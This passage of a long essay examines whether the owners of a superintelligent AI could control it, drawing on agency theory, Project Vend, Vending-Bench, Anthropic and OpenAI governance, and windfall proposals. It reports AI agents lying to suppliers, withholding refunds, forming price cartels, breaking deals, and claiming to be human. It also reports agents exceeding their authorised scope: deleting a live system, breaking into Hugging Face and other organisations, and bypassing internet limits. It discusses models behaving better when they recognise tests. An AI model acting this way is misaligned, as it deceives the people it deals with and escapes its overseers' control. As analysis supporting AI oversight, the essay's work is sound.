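To be willing to stop the system, the owners also need a good alternative to it. If their system earns $100 million a day and the next best one would earn $10 million, theirs could divert almost $90 million a day and they would still be better off keeping it, even if they knew it was doing so. A large lead over rivals therefore weakens the owners' position against their own system.

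The biggest difference is that the owner in the example knows her manager can either work or coast, and is unsure only about which he chose. A superintelligence might have options its owners had never imagined, so they couldn't write rules against them. Most economic models of this kind assume that the owner knows the agent's options, and most also assume that a court will enforce the contract. Very few include a principal who is less capable than the agent. Small changes in assumptions can also reverse a model's results, so findings about salesmen or chief executives transfer poorly to a superintelligence. New models would help estimate how much an AI might skim from ordinary work, but they wouldn't help much with unforeseen actions, since the modeller would have to put those in by hand.

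### Are clever agents more dangerous?

Hanson thinks the research on agency should reassure people. His Overcoming Bias post *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* replies to Christiano's *What failure looks like*, which describes systems that pursue measurable goals until people have lost control. Hanson accepts that AI agents would earn rents and sometimes fail their principals, but he expects those losses to grow roughly in proportion to the work done. Christiano's story requires people to end up worse off than before, and Hanson knows of nothing in the research that supports this.

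He points out that economists usually model agents as perfectly rational, and so in a sense infinitely clever, yet find only modest losses. He also asks the reader to imagine a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, choosing people to manage the kingdom. He argues that it is far from obvious that the child does worse with more capable ministers. He concludes that anyone who thinks AI is radically different has to show why.

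The point about perfect rationality is weaker than it seems, because the principals in those models are usually perfectly rational too. A child monarch with a regent is a better comparison, but the monarch's safety depends largely on other adults, such as relatives, judges and rival ministers, who are about as clever as the regent and can tell when he is stealing. If a system were far ahead of every other, its owners would have no one of similar ability to check it for them.

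Hanson also lists conditions that make agents harder to control, including more hidden information and actions, noisier results, and agents who are hard to replace or who can easily coordinate with one another. A company with a single superintelligence would probably face most of these conditions. So it is reasonable to expect serious trouble even if Hanson is right that cleverness alone does no harm.

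Christiano has answered that his scenario doesn't need unusually large rents. If AI systems keep an ordinary share of what they produce and use it to gain influence, that influence will add up. A system that handles $1 trillion of business a year and diverts 1 percent has $10 billion a year to spend, even though its owners might be richer than ever. Agency theory can help estimate the share diverted, but it doesn't predict how the system would use the money.

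This seems the better account of the danger to owners, although it depends on the system being able to accumulate resources. A model that the developer wipes after each task can't do that, but one with a long memory, a budget and control over suppliers could.

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) combines the economic theory of agents with the law's approach to them. Kolt takes an example from Mustafa Suleyman, who proposed telling an AI to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction gives the goal but doesn't specify which methods the agent may use, when it must ask permission, or whether it may hire other agents. With human agents, the common law fills many of these gaps, partly through a duty of loyalty. Kolt doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on systems whose decisions people can't interpret and which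 act at enormous speed and scale. He calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to make AI agents visible and to assign liability for what they do. Someone has since run a test similar to Suleyman's on a smaller scale.

### Project Vend

In early 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose what to sell, set the prices and talked to customers on the office messaging system. Andon Labs' staff stocked the shop and secretly acted as the wholesaler.

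The AI agent Claudius lost money, according to Anthropic. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes at a loss and for a while told people to pay into an account that didn't exist. When someone asked why it gave a discount to Anthropic employees, who made up about 99 percent of its customers, it announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Overnight, it also began claiming to be a person and promised to deliver goods while wearing a blue blazer.

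Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, a customer database, better web access, and branches in New York and London. Loss-making weeks became rare. The agent still couldn't make payments itself, so it needed a person for every purchase.

Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI boss called Seymour Cash, which set targets and approved financial decisions. This is a small test of whether one AI can supervise another. Discounts fell by about 80 percent and free items by half. But Seymour approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, tripled the number of refunds and doubled the store credits. In one message it also miscalculated how far it was from its sales target by about $64. Some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. They ran on the same model, and Anthropic concluded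 that they shared many blind spots.

Anthropic got better results by making Claudius look up costs and delivery times before quoting, which led to higher prices, longer waits and fewer promises it couldn't keep. People still had to intervene. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the future price of onions until an employee told them that American law has banned such contracts since 1958. Claudius also offered someone a job as a security guard for less than the minimum wage, and an employee persuaded it that a colleague had been elected chief executive.

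Customers outside the company were harder on the agent. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that Wall Street Journal reporters, who had a machine in their newsroom, talked the agent into giving away its whole inventory. Briefly's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* adds that the agent started with $1,000 and bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. The agent's main weakness in these trials was that it tried to please everybody, so it was easy to take advantage of but also easy to correct.

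### Lies and cartels in a simulated market

Andon Labs also built Vending-Bench, a simulation in which an agent runs one vending machine over about 2,000 messages. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder version that lasts a simulated year, includes suppliers who try to take advantage of the agent, and averages each model's results over five runs. In a variant called the Arena, several models compete.

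In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,017 over a simulated year, Inc. reports, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached $5,478. Claude's money doubled four times in that year, which took the Omegas 32 hours.

Opus 4.6 succeeded partly by lying. It told a supplier that it bought more than 500 units a month exclusively from them, though it had been ordering from others. The supplier cut its price by 40 percent, according to the unofficial site Claude World. The model also promised a customer a $3.50 refund, then decided not to pay it, and in its end-of-year review it listed avoiding refunds among its successful strategies. In the Arena, it organised its competitors into a cartel, and the price of bottled water rose to $3. Futurism reports that the model also steered competitors towards expensive suppliers and denied this months later.

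An owner who looked only at the bank balance would have rated this agent the best manager yet. Like a person with a badly designed bonus, the agent used tactics that each worked within the year, while lawsuits and lost customers might take longer to appear.

The July round put Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3 on the same simulated street, all buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. According to TechCrunch, quoted in Reece (2026), Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, got the others to agree, and then charged $2.14, giving up one cent of a 65-cent margin to become the cheapest seller.

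Opus 5 won the round with a record average of $11,182. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that the models emailed one another under pseudonyms. Opus 5 broke eleven agreements, Sol two and Kimi K3 one. According to TechFeed, Opus 5 abandoned a deal with Kimi K3 and did not tell it for a week. Opus 5 also set up a wholesale business without being told to, and offered rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 invented bids from other suppliers and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds.

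A model could also win without cheating. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 in April using clean tactics, although its source is Altman, who was praising his own company's product. Claude's behavior also did not worsen with every new model. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 still joined some price cartels, but less often than earlier models, and that it earned less. Less than two weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that the old tactics had returned. Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations. It also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices.

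Other researchers have criticised the test's design. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) points out that a language model writes the suppliers' replies in Vending-Bench, so two runs of the same agent can differ by luck. *CoffeeBench* (2026) objects that most studies put a single agent in a scripted setting, which can't reveal collusion between agents. *AutoVend* (2026), one of the newest of these tests, tracks performance at each of several sites because a final balance, like the annual accounts an owner reads, reveals little about why an agent succeeded.

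### Shops with real rent

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop managed by Luna, an agent that ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The founders gave Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. The founders expect AI-run businesses to come anyway and want to be first so they can monitor every interaction.

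Luna, an AI agent, chose the stock, designed the shop and hired two people, while humans signed the lease and helped with permits. SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Luna scheduled no one for opening day and found a worker at the last minute. Luna also did not tell applicants at the start of interviews that their boss would be an AI. Andon Labs formally employs the staff and guarantees their pay, which protects them from the agent's mistakes but makes the trial less like an independent company.

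Luna predicted a profit within three months, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, but the founders thought this unlikely. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports that the shop was down $62,000 after four months. Rent would account for $30,000 of that. If losses continued at the same rate, the remaining $38,000 would last about ten weeks.

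Luna approved every request for time off, including some that left the shop unstaffed and forced it to close. It posted an employee's salary in a public channel. Employees arrived late 27 times, and Luna usually replied with some version of "no worries". But Employment Practices Solutions' *What Happens When AI is in Charge?* (2026) relays a report in Time that the agent dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. The employee handbook had dropped out of Luna's working memory, which delayed its response. This must have been worse for the staff than a strict or a lenient manager, because they couldn't know which rules applied.

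A café in Stockholm run by another Andon Labs agent, Mona, had a better start, judging by the headline of PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). But the report covers only the first two weeks, and a new café with a famous manager would probably attract visitors however well it was run.

Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes a shorter trial. The company gave an agent a computer, a phone app with 61 users and $350, and told it to grow the business as much as possible. The agent made some good changes to the app but spent most of its 24 hours looking for a way to reach customers. It gained five users and no revenue. The company reports a loss of $447 in the headline, but the balance fell by only $99.50. It accuses the agent of lying and sending spam, and did not think the results were good enough to let it run longer.

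None of these agents could have built the Omegas' empire. Models that made thousands of dollars in a simulated market lost money running real shops. Either real customers and staff are much harder to deal with, or the simulation is too easy, or both.

### Agents that went outside their instructions

An agent with more technical skill can do more damage. In December 2025, a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business was assigned a routine bug. It decided that the most efficient fix was to delete and rebuild the live system, which caused a 13-hour outage. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, use the case to show that testing before release can miss problems that arise afterwards. They interviewed 14 experts and found that people review an agent's work less critically once it has proved useful, and gradually hand over authority they never meant to give. In June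 2026, they wrote that nobody had confirmed a real case of AI operating outside human control.

While OpenAI was testing how well its agents could attack computer systems, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board nobody had approved. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they did so mainly to find out how the test scored them. According to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI realised on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, four days after Hugging Face had announced the attack.

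At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the tests went back to April and that one model's malicious software ran on 15 systems. In September, an agent in an OpenAI training run bypassed a restriction on Internet access and consulted an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

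| Case | What the developer authorised | What the agents did | Time until the developer reacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | A test of hacking skills in isolation | Attacked Hugging Face on 11–13 July | Nine days from the start of the attack |
| Anthropic, April to July | Security tests | Broke into three real organisations | Up to about four months before disclosure |
| OpenAI, September | Training with limited Internet access | Consulted an outside chatbot | Within days |

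In the first two cases, the agents had instructions to attack something, so we can explain what they did without assuming they were determined to escape. They pursued the task beyond the boundary the developer had in mind. This may reassure an owner only slightly, because a company that tells its system to win customers or cut costs has the same difficulty making the boundary clear, and the Hugging Face attack lasted only three days.

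### When the developers stopped

The developers stopped some of their work after these incidents. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release. The company also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Six days later it began to release GPT-6 Astra. Willison's *GPT‑6 Astra* (2026) notes that the model cost the same as Anthropic's competing Fable models and was due to reach all paying ChatGPT users within days.

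After the September incident, OpenAI went further and halted the remaining training and testing of its most capable models, and any other use of them that involved tools. It promised to resume only when it was confident it had added enough safeguards. It also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). By 19 November, less than eight weeks after the pause, it had released GPT-6.2 Astra. The higher version number doesn't show that OpenAI had fixed the fault.

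Anthropic stopped its external hacking tests and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It published that account on 31 August and released Claude Fable 5.1 the next day and Opus 5.5 three weeks later.

These decisions are evidence that a company in a race can sometimes stop. OpenAI withheld a finished product because of a fault that customers might not have noticed for months. But the pauses were short and mainly affected training and testing. Revenue at both companies grew by about half in the third quarter, when most of the pauses took place. No leading developer is known to have switched off the system that brings in most of its revenue.

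The people who ordered the pauses worked inside the companies and could see the evidence, but most shareholders could only read about it afterwards. If a manager had decided to continue and keep quiet, those shareholders would have had little chance of finding out.

### What small shops reveal about a superintelligence

Some of the failures in these trials came from incompetence. A better model won't invent a bank account or forget to staff a shop on opening day. But people caught Claudius and Luna largely because they made their mistakes in public. As models improve, owners will lose that warning, and they may wrongly take the lack of visible mistakes as a sign that the system is loyal.

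The dishonest tactics, by contrast, made money. They varied a good deal between models, which suggests that developers can influence this behaviour through training, though Fable 5 and Opus 5 make it hard to believe that they can do so reliably. Anthropic reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deception among its recent models. Five days later, Andon Labs published the run with the eleven broken agreements. Both findings could be accurate, because Anthropic used standard audits, while Andon Labs put the model in a competitive market and scored it on profit. An owner would want the second kind of test, since a company would use the system to compete for profit.

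Another weakness of simulations is that a model may know it is in one. According to *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*, the models knew that the market was imaginary. People who bluff at poker don't necessarily cheat their customers, so the results may exaggerate how badly a model would treat real suppliers. Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson replies that nobody has established that models separate games from real life as people do. It is just as possible that the results understate the problem, because a model that recognises a safety test may behave better in it than it would at work, which in a superintelligence would be the treacherous turn described earlier.

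Counting incidents doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a developer's checks catch half of all unauthorised actions. If it finds ten in a year, there were probably about twenty. The next year's system commits forty but hides them well enough that the checks catch only one in ten. The developer finds four and reports a 60 percent improvement. To interpret that count, it would need to know what share of violations its checks miss. It could estimate this by planting known violations, but people would have to design them, and a superintelligence might commit ones that no person would think to plant.

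The 2026 cases provide one measurement of how long people take to react, which directly affects whether they can stop a system. OpenAI took nine days to connect the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents, even though Hugging Face had already announced the attack. A system thinking fifty times as fast as a person would have done more than a year's thinking in that time.

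## Who has legal authority over the company, the system and its earnings?

Managers gave the orders when OpenAI and Anthropic paused parts of their work in 2026. Managers get their authority from a board of directors, and directors get theirs from whoever can elect and remove them. The AI system is not part of this chain. Legally, it is the company's property, although some legal scholars think a system could get round this status and others think lawmakers should change it.

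### Money, contracts and inventions

An AI system can't own anything, so the money it earns belongs to the company that runs it, not directly to the company's shareholders. Shareholders have a claim on whatever the directors decide to pay out, which may be nothing for years.

The company also has to keep the promises its system makes. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, under which two computer programs can form a binding contract even if no person knew about it. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger over a promise made by its website's chatbot. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own words.

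In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange led automated programs to trade at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange reversed the trades, and a Singapore court held that this broke its contract. The judges considered what the programmer knew when he wrote the program that profited, and found that he had not set out to exploit a mistake. It is unclear whose knowledge would count if a system had rewritten itself many times.

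Owners may have a weaker claim to the system's inventions than to its income. American appeals courts held in 2022 that only a person can be an inventor and in 2025 that copyright requires a human author. If Tegmark's Prometheus had made its films without human help, anyone could have copied them legally once this became known. A company whose system invents things without human help would do better to keep them secret than to publish them and hope for patents, which gives it another reason to hide what the system can do.

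### Companies without members

The law professor Shawn Bayern argued in 2014 that software could control property under existing law. His method uses a limited liability company (LLC), a business whose owners are called members. Someone forms an LLC, signs an operating agreement that commits it to do whatever a certain program decides, and then resigns. The company now has no members, but it still exists and can own money, sign contracts and sue, with the program making its decisions.

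Many LLC laws dissolve a company that has had no members for 90 days. Bayern thought the operating agreement could override this rule in some states. He and others also described a way around it, in which two LLCs own each other, so that each has a member even though no person owns either.

Another law professor, Lynn LoPucki, took the idea further in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018). He expected criminals to find such companies useful, since there would be nobody to imprison, and he doubted that lawmakers could stop them. States and countries compete for companies' registration fees, so a company banned by one could move to another.

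Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who writes about AI, replied that courts would refuse to read the statutes this way, because legislators plainly assumed that companies would have people behind them. Delaware, where most large American companies register, dissolves an LLC that has lost its last member unless that member's representatives act within 90 days. It also requires a corporation's directors to be human. Utah and Idaho have passed laws against treating AI as a legal person, but Bayern's method doesn't need the AI to be one, because the LLC is the legal person. As far as anyone has reported, no court has ruled on such a company.

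Scherer is probably right about how a judge would rule, but someone would have to bring a case first. A system that manages a thousand suppliers could pay a supplier that nobody owns, and the invoice would look like any other. If the owners found out, they would have a good legal claim to the money. A superintelligence wouldn't need Bayern's method, because it could pay a person to be the supplier's member and do as the system asked.

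### Should the system own what it earns?

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose giving capable AI systems the right to make contracts, hold property and sue people who harm them. They argue for this mainly to protect people, and their argument does not depend on the systems having feelings.

A simple game can model a conflict between people and a misaligned system. Suppose each side gets 3 if neither attacks and 1 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each side then does better by attacking, whatever the other does, because 5 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. Now suppose the two sides can trade, which gives each of them 3 more as long as there is peace. Peace then gives each side 6, while attacking a peaceful opponent still gives only 5, so each side prefers peace if it expects the other to keep it.

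Trade on this scale requires enforceable rights. Under current law, a developer could promise its system a share of the profits and then keep the money, so the system has no reason to rely on the promise.

The scheme's weak point is that these payoffs may change. If the system becomes so capable that human work adds only 1 to its side of the trade, peace is again worth less to it (4) than attacking (5). A system that could legally own property could also save its earnings until it no longer needed to trade. The 1 percent that Christiano worried a system might divert would become a lawful wage. Salib and Goldstein's scheme therefore looks most useful for systems that are strong enough to be dangerous but still depend on people.

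Owners would also object, because a developer that has spent tens of billions of dollars on a system expects to own its earnings. A law could let the developer recover its costs and then take a fixed share of the earnings, which would make the system something like a business partner. But a partner can refuse to renew the deal, and the owners would have lost some of the control that the scheme was supposed to make safe.

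### Anthropic after its listing

At existing developers, the question is which people have authority. Anthropic has five classes of shares, and three of them carry no claim on its profits.

| Class | Held by | Vote | Profits | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and others | One per share, 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes | No end date |
| N | Amazon, Google, other partners and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | None unless the law requires one | Yes | Becomes Class A on sale to an unrelated buyer |
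| F | Seven founders, through Founder LLC | 50.1% of the general vote | No | After most founders have left |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of seven directors | No | No end date |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | No | With Class F |

The founders' power comes from a single Class F share. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that selling new stock can't dilute it. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use the share, so any four can direct it. If they can't form a majority, the share generally votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares. Seven founders can tie only if someone abstains, but six could tie even if everyone voted.

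The founders would keep this power after giving away most of their wealth. Their holdings, as listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, add up to about 1.7 billion Class A shares, roughly a tenth of the company. After donating the 80 percent they have pledged, they will own between 2 and 3 percent and still have a majority of the votes.

Class F begins to end when fewer than three of the seven remain for 90 consecutive days. The company takes back the share 450 days later, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, so the whole process lasts about a year and a half. Class A holders would then elect the three directors that the trust doesn't. This would take time, because the board would also divide into three groups serving three-year terms, as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports. Companies once used this arrangement to discourage hostile takeovers.

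Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to let people with no financial stake in the company choose most of its board. Its trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that trustees appoint their own successors and serve one-year terms that they can renew indefinitely. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, under the terms described in the IPO filing, they have no authority over daily management or strategy. They can't dismiss the chief executive directly, but they can choose directors who will, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*

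The trust's majority also depends on all four of its seats being full. One of them needs an additional approval, as Zinner's account shows. In early October, before the listing, loops (2026) reported in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that one of the four seats was empty and that the chief executive could break a tied vote. With that seat empty, the board has three directors from the trust and three others, and if the two groups disagree, Dario Amodei decides.

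Sources disagree about whether anyone can overrule the trust. The charter that loops examined gave shareholders no way to convert the trust's share without the trust's consent, so any such power would have to be in the trust's own agreement, which isn't public. Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from the later prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The employees would use their Class E votes, which depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. If he is right, the trust becomes stronger when the founders leave, because Class E expires with Class F.

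Anthropic tells investors in its filing that Class A holders generally can't affect the outcome of any vote, and warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The risks it lists include blackmail by models that nobody controls, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Mowshowitz quotes. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that the company may also make decisions that conflict with its financial interests. Like the disclosure about closing the loop, these warnings make it harder for shareholders to complain later.

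Anthropic's suppliers have influence through their contracts. After the listing, Amazon owned 14.6 percent of the company and Google 13.4 percent, but their shares carried no ordinary votes. Zinner points out that suppliers' contracts set when Anthropic can draw on promised financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. There is no sign that any supplier has used these rights to pressure the company.

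### OpenAI, its foundation and Microsoft

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and set up a company in 2019 to raise money. The company capped investors' returns, at 100 times their investment for the first investors, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. In May 2019, Altman said that OpenAI had no idea how it would make money. He said it had made investors a "soft promise" to build a generally intelligent system and then ask it how to earn them a return, and he insisted that he was serious. Under that plan, the system would have proposed how to make money, and people would have had to decide whether to follow the proposal.

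OpenAI removed the cap in October 2025, when its company became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. Like Anthropic, OpenAI Group must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the shares and Microsoft about 27 percent. Both percentages have probably fallen as new investors have bought in. Even so, the Foundation keeps control because it alone can appoint and remove the company's directors. It also has a right to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after fifteen years.

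The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained further conditions before allowing the change. A Safety and Security Committee at the Foundation can order the company to take precautions or halt a release. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not profits. But nearly everyone on the company's board at the time was also on the Foundation's, so the Foundation's directors were mostly supervising themselves. The conditions required the Foundation to add, within a year, some directors who were not on the company's board.

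Microsoft's original licence to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, and OpenAI's nonprofit board could decide when the company had built it. The board could therefore have denied Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, rights to a new system by declaring it AGI. An agreement in October 2025 gave that decision to an independent panel of experts. It also extended Microsoft's licence for models and products to 2032, including those built after AGI, but required OpenAI to share revenue with Microsoft only until the panel confirmed AGI.

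OpenAI and Microsoft changed the terms again in April 2026. OpenAI now pays Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total, regardless of what its technology achieves. Microsoft's licence still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive.

This makes it difficult for OpenAI to be the lone developer in the scenario. If it sold a superintelligence before 2032, Microsoft would have a legal right to use the same model and would have enough chips to run it. But under the 2025 agreement, Microsoft's rights to models meant only for internal use were to end in 2030, or sooner if the panel confirmed AGI. The companies' April announcement did not mention any change to that. OpenAI may therefore have a legal reason, as well as a commercial one, to keep its best system to itself.

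### A plan nobody can evaluate

Suppose each company's system proposes selling new control software to electricity suppliers in forty countries. It forecasts $50 billion of profit in the first year, and the buyers want an answer within a week. After three days, the safety staff report that they have found nothing wrong with the plan, but they don't understand it.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, could probably approve the plan himself as ordinary business, but a cautious chief executive would take it to the board. The board can meet within a day, and four votes are enough to reject the plan. The board's safety and risk committee is made up of the head of Novartis and a former White House official.

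Directors who approved it would take a small legal risk. Delaware judges rarely second-guess a business decision, but they expect directors to inform themselves first. In 1985 its supreme court held directors liable for selling a company after a two-hour meeting with hardly any documents. Delaware has since let companies shield directors from damages for mere carelessness. The law also protects directors who rely in good faith on an expert, but it refers to officers, employees and other persons, and an AI system is none of these.

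The trust can't veto the plan. To stop it, the trust would have to replace directors who supported the plan, and the new directors would then have to outvote the rest. This might be possible within a week if the trustees heard about the plan on the first day. Anthropic said in 2023 that the trust would receive notice of actions that could significantly alter the business, but someone at the company would have to decide that the plan was such an action.

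The founders' 50.1 percent is little use in an emergency, because a Delaware company must normally give at least ten days' notice of a shareholders' meeting, and even a successful vote could replace only three of the seven directors. Their influence over the plan comes from their jobs, since Dario Amodei is chief executive and his sister Daniela is president and chairs the board.

Outside shareholders can sell their shares or sue, though The Tech Portal reports that many who invested before the listing must wait up to 180 days to sell. In a listed public benefit corporation, anyone with $2 million of stock (about 24,000 Anthropic shares at the offer price) can ask a court to make the directors weigh the public interest. A judge could suspend the plan within days but would want evidence that it was harmful, and the safety staff have found none.

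OpenAI's chief executive and board could approve or reject the plan in the same way. Its shareholders would find it harder to sue, because they would need to own at least 2 percent of the company, which is unlisted. The Safety and Security Committee could probably block the sale of the software if it counted as releasing an AI system. The committee's authority would be less clear if OpenAI kept the system internal and sold only ordinary-looking programs that the system had written. The Foundation could replace the company's directors, and it would hear about the plan quickly because the two boards overlap. However, some of the people reviewing the decision would also have made it.

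Both structures include several powers to stop a plan but hardly any requirement that somebody understand it first, so a plan goes ahead if everyone is merely unsure about it. Either board could reverse this with a single resolution that no plan may proceed until the safety staff can explain it. On listing day Amodei promised something close to this for the systems themselves, saying that the company would take "as long as is necessary" over training and deployment, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The company could drop that promise much more easily than a rule in its charter. Mowshowitz also understands the prospectus to mean that Anthropic won't slow development unless the rest of the industry does.

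### Five days in November 2023

Altman's dismissal in 2023 failed even though OpenAI's directors had the legal right to dismiss him. Four of the six members of the nonprofit's board voted for it on 17 November. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to the company, had no seat on the board and received only a few minutes' warning.

By Monday Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and to any employees who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, including Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier. Many employees also had money at stake, because they had been about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. Late on Tuesday the company announced Altman's return, and only one of the four directors who had removed him stayed on the board.

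The board controlled the legal entity, and no court overruled it. But the company's value lay in its staff, who could leave, and in computing power that Microsoft supplied and could provide to someone else instead. The directors also barely explained their decision, so employees had little reason to side with them.

Anthropic's trustees would face similar pressures if they tried to force out its chief executive. They would also face one that OpenAI's directors didn't, because Anthropic's shares now trade publicly and everyone could watch the company lose value in real time. The trustees' best defence would be to explain their decision clearly in public, which would be hard if the problem were a plan that nobody understood.

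### Who should receive the proceeds?

Several proposals would spread the earnings more widely without changing who runs the company. The oldest is the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues set out in 2020. Under it, a developer would promise to give away part of any enormous profits it later made. The developer would give up little by promising this while such profits are unlikely, and would be bound by the promise if they came.

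In one illustrative version, a company owes nothing on annual profits below 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent on profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of world output, 20 percent on profits between 1 and 10 percent, and 50 percent on anything above that. With world output at $120 trillion, payments start once annual profits pass $120 billion. A company with $2.4 trillion in profits would owe about $251 billion, or roughly a tenth.

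The clause applies to profits, and a company can avoid reporting profits by spending the money, as the Omegas did at first. A developer that spent all its income on data centres could become very powerful while owing nothing for years. A clause based on revenue or on the company's value would be harder to avoid, though it might force a developer to pay when it was losing money.

Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) instead proposes that a company building AGI sell shares to investors worldwide, under the supervision of its home government. People and governments elsewhere would then gain from the company's success and have less reason to attack it or start a rival. He presents this as more realistic than an international project because it uses existing laws and markets.

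Anthropic's listing partly tests the idea of wide ownership. Investors can now buy a claim on the company's future profits, but they get no real say in how it earns them. People without savings can't buy shares, and they may be the people who lose their jobs to the system. Wide ownership could also give managers more freedom, since millions of small shareholders rarely act together.

A company can also set aside shares for people who can't buy them. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced a fund that will receive 5 percent of the company's shares if shareholders approve. The board may add 2 percent for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a baseline. The fund might give to charities or pay groups of people directly, such as workers who have lost their jobs. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026) points out that the "roughly 20%" of shares Anthropic describes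 as dedicated to the public good consists mostly of existing pledges by founders and staff.

Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* reports that the company had not explained how it would calculate the formula's 50 percent steps, what the baseline was or whether there was a ceiling. If the company's value rises tenfold, the fund could own 15 percent if each step builds on the previous one (five steps), or 41 percent if every step is half of the original baseline (eighteen steps). The extra shares are optional, and the fund is a wholly owned subsidiary, so Anthropic keeps control of the shares until it gives them away.

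A windfall clause would at least give someone the right to sue. But its top rate applies only to profits above $12 trillion, more than twice what the US federal government collects in a year. A court might have difficulty making a company that profitable pay what it owed.

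## Would governments notice and step in?

A court can't enforce a windfall clause unless someone outside the company knows what it has earned, and officials can't restrain a superintelligence they don't know exists. In Tegmark's story, nobody outside the team ever finds out about the AI. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain briefs a few dozen officials early on. In the scenario where its chief executive takes over, the government knows a great deal about the AI but doesn't know whom it obeys.

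### Models that stay inside the company

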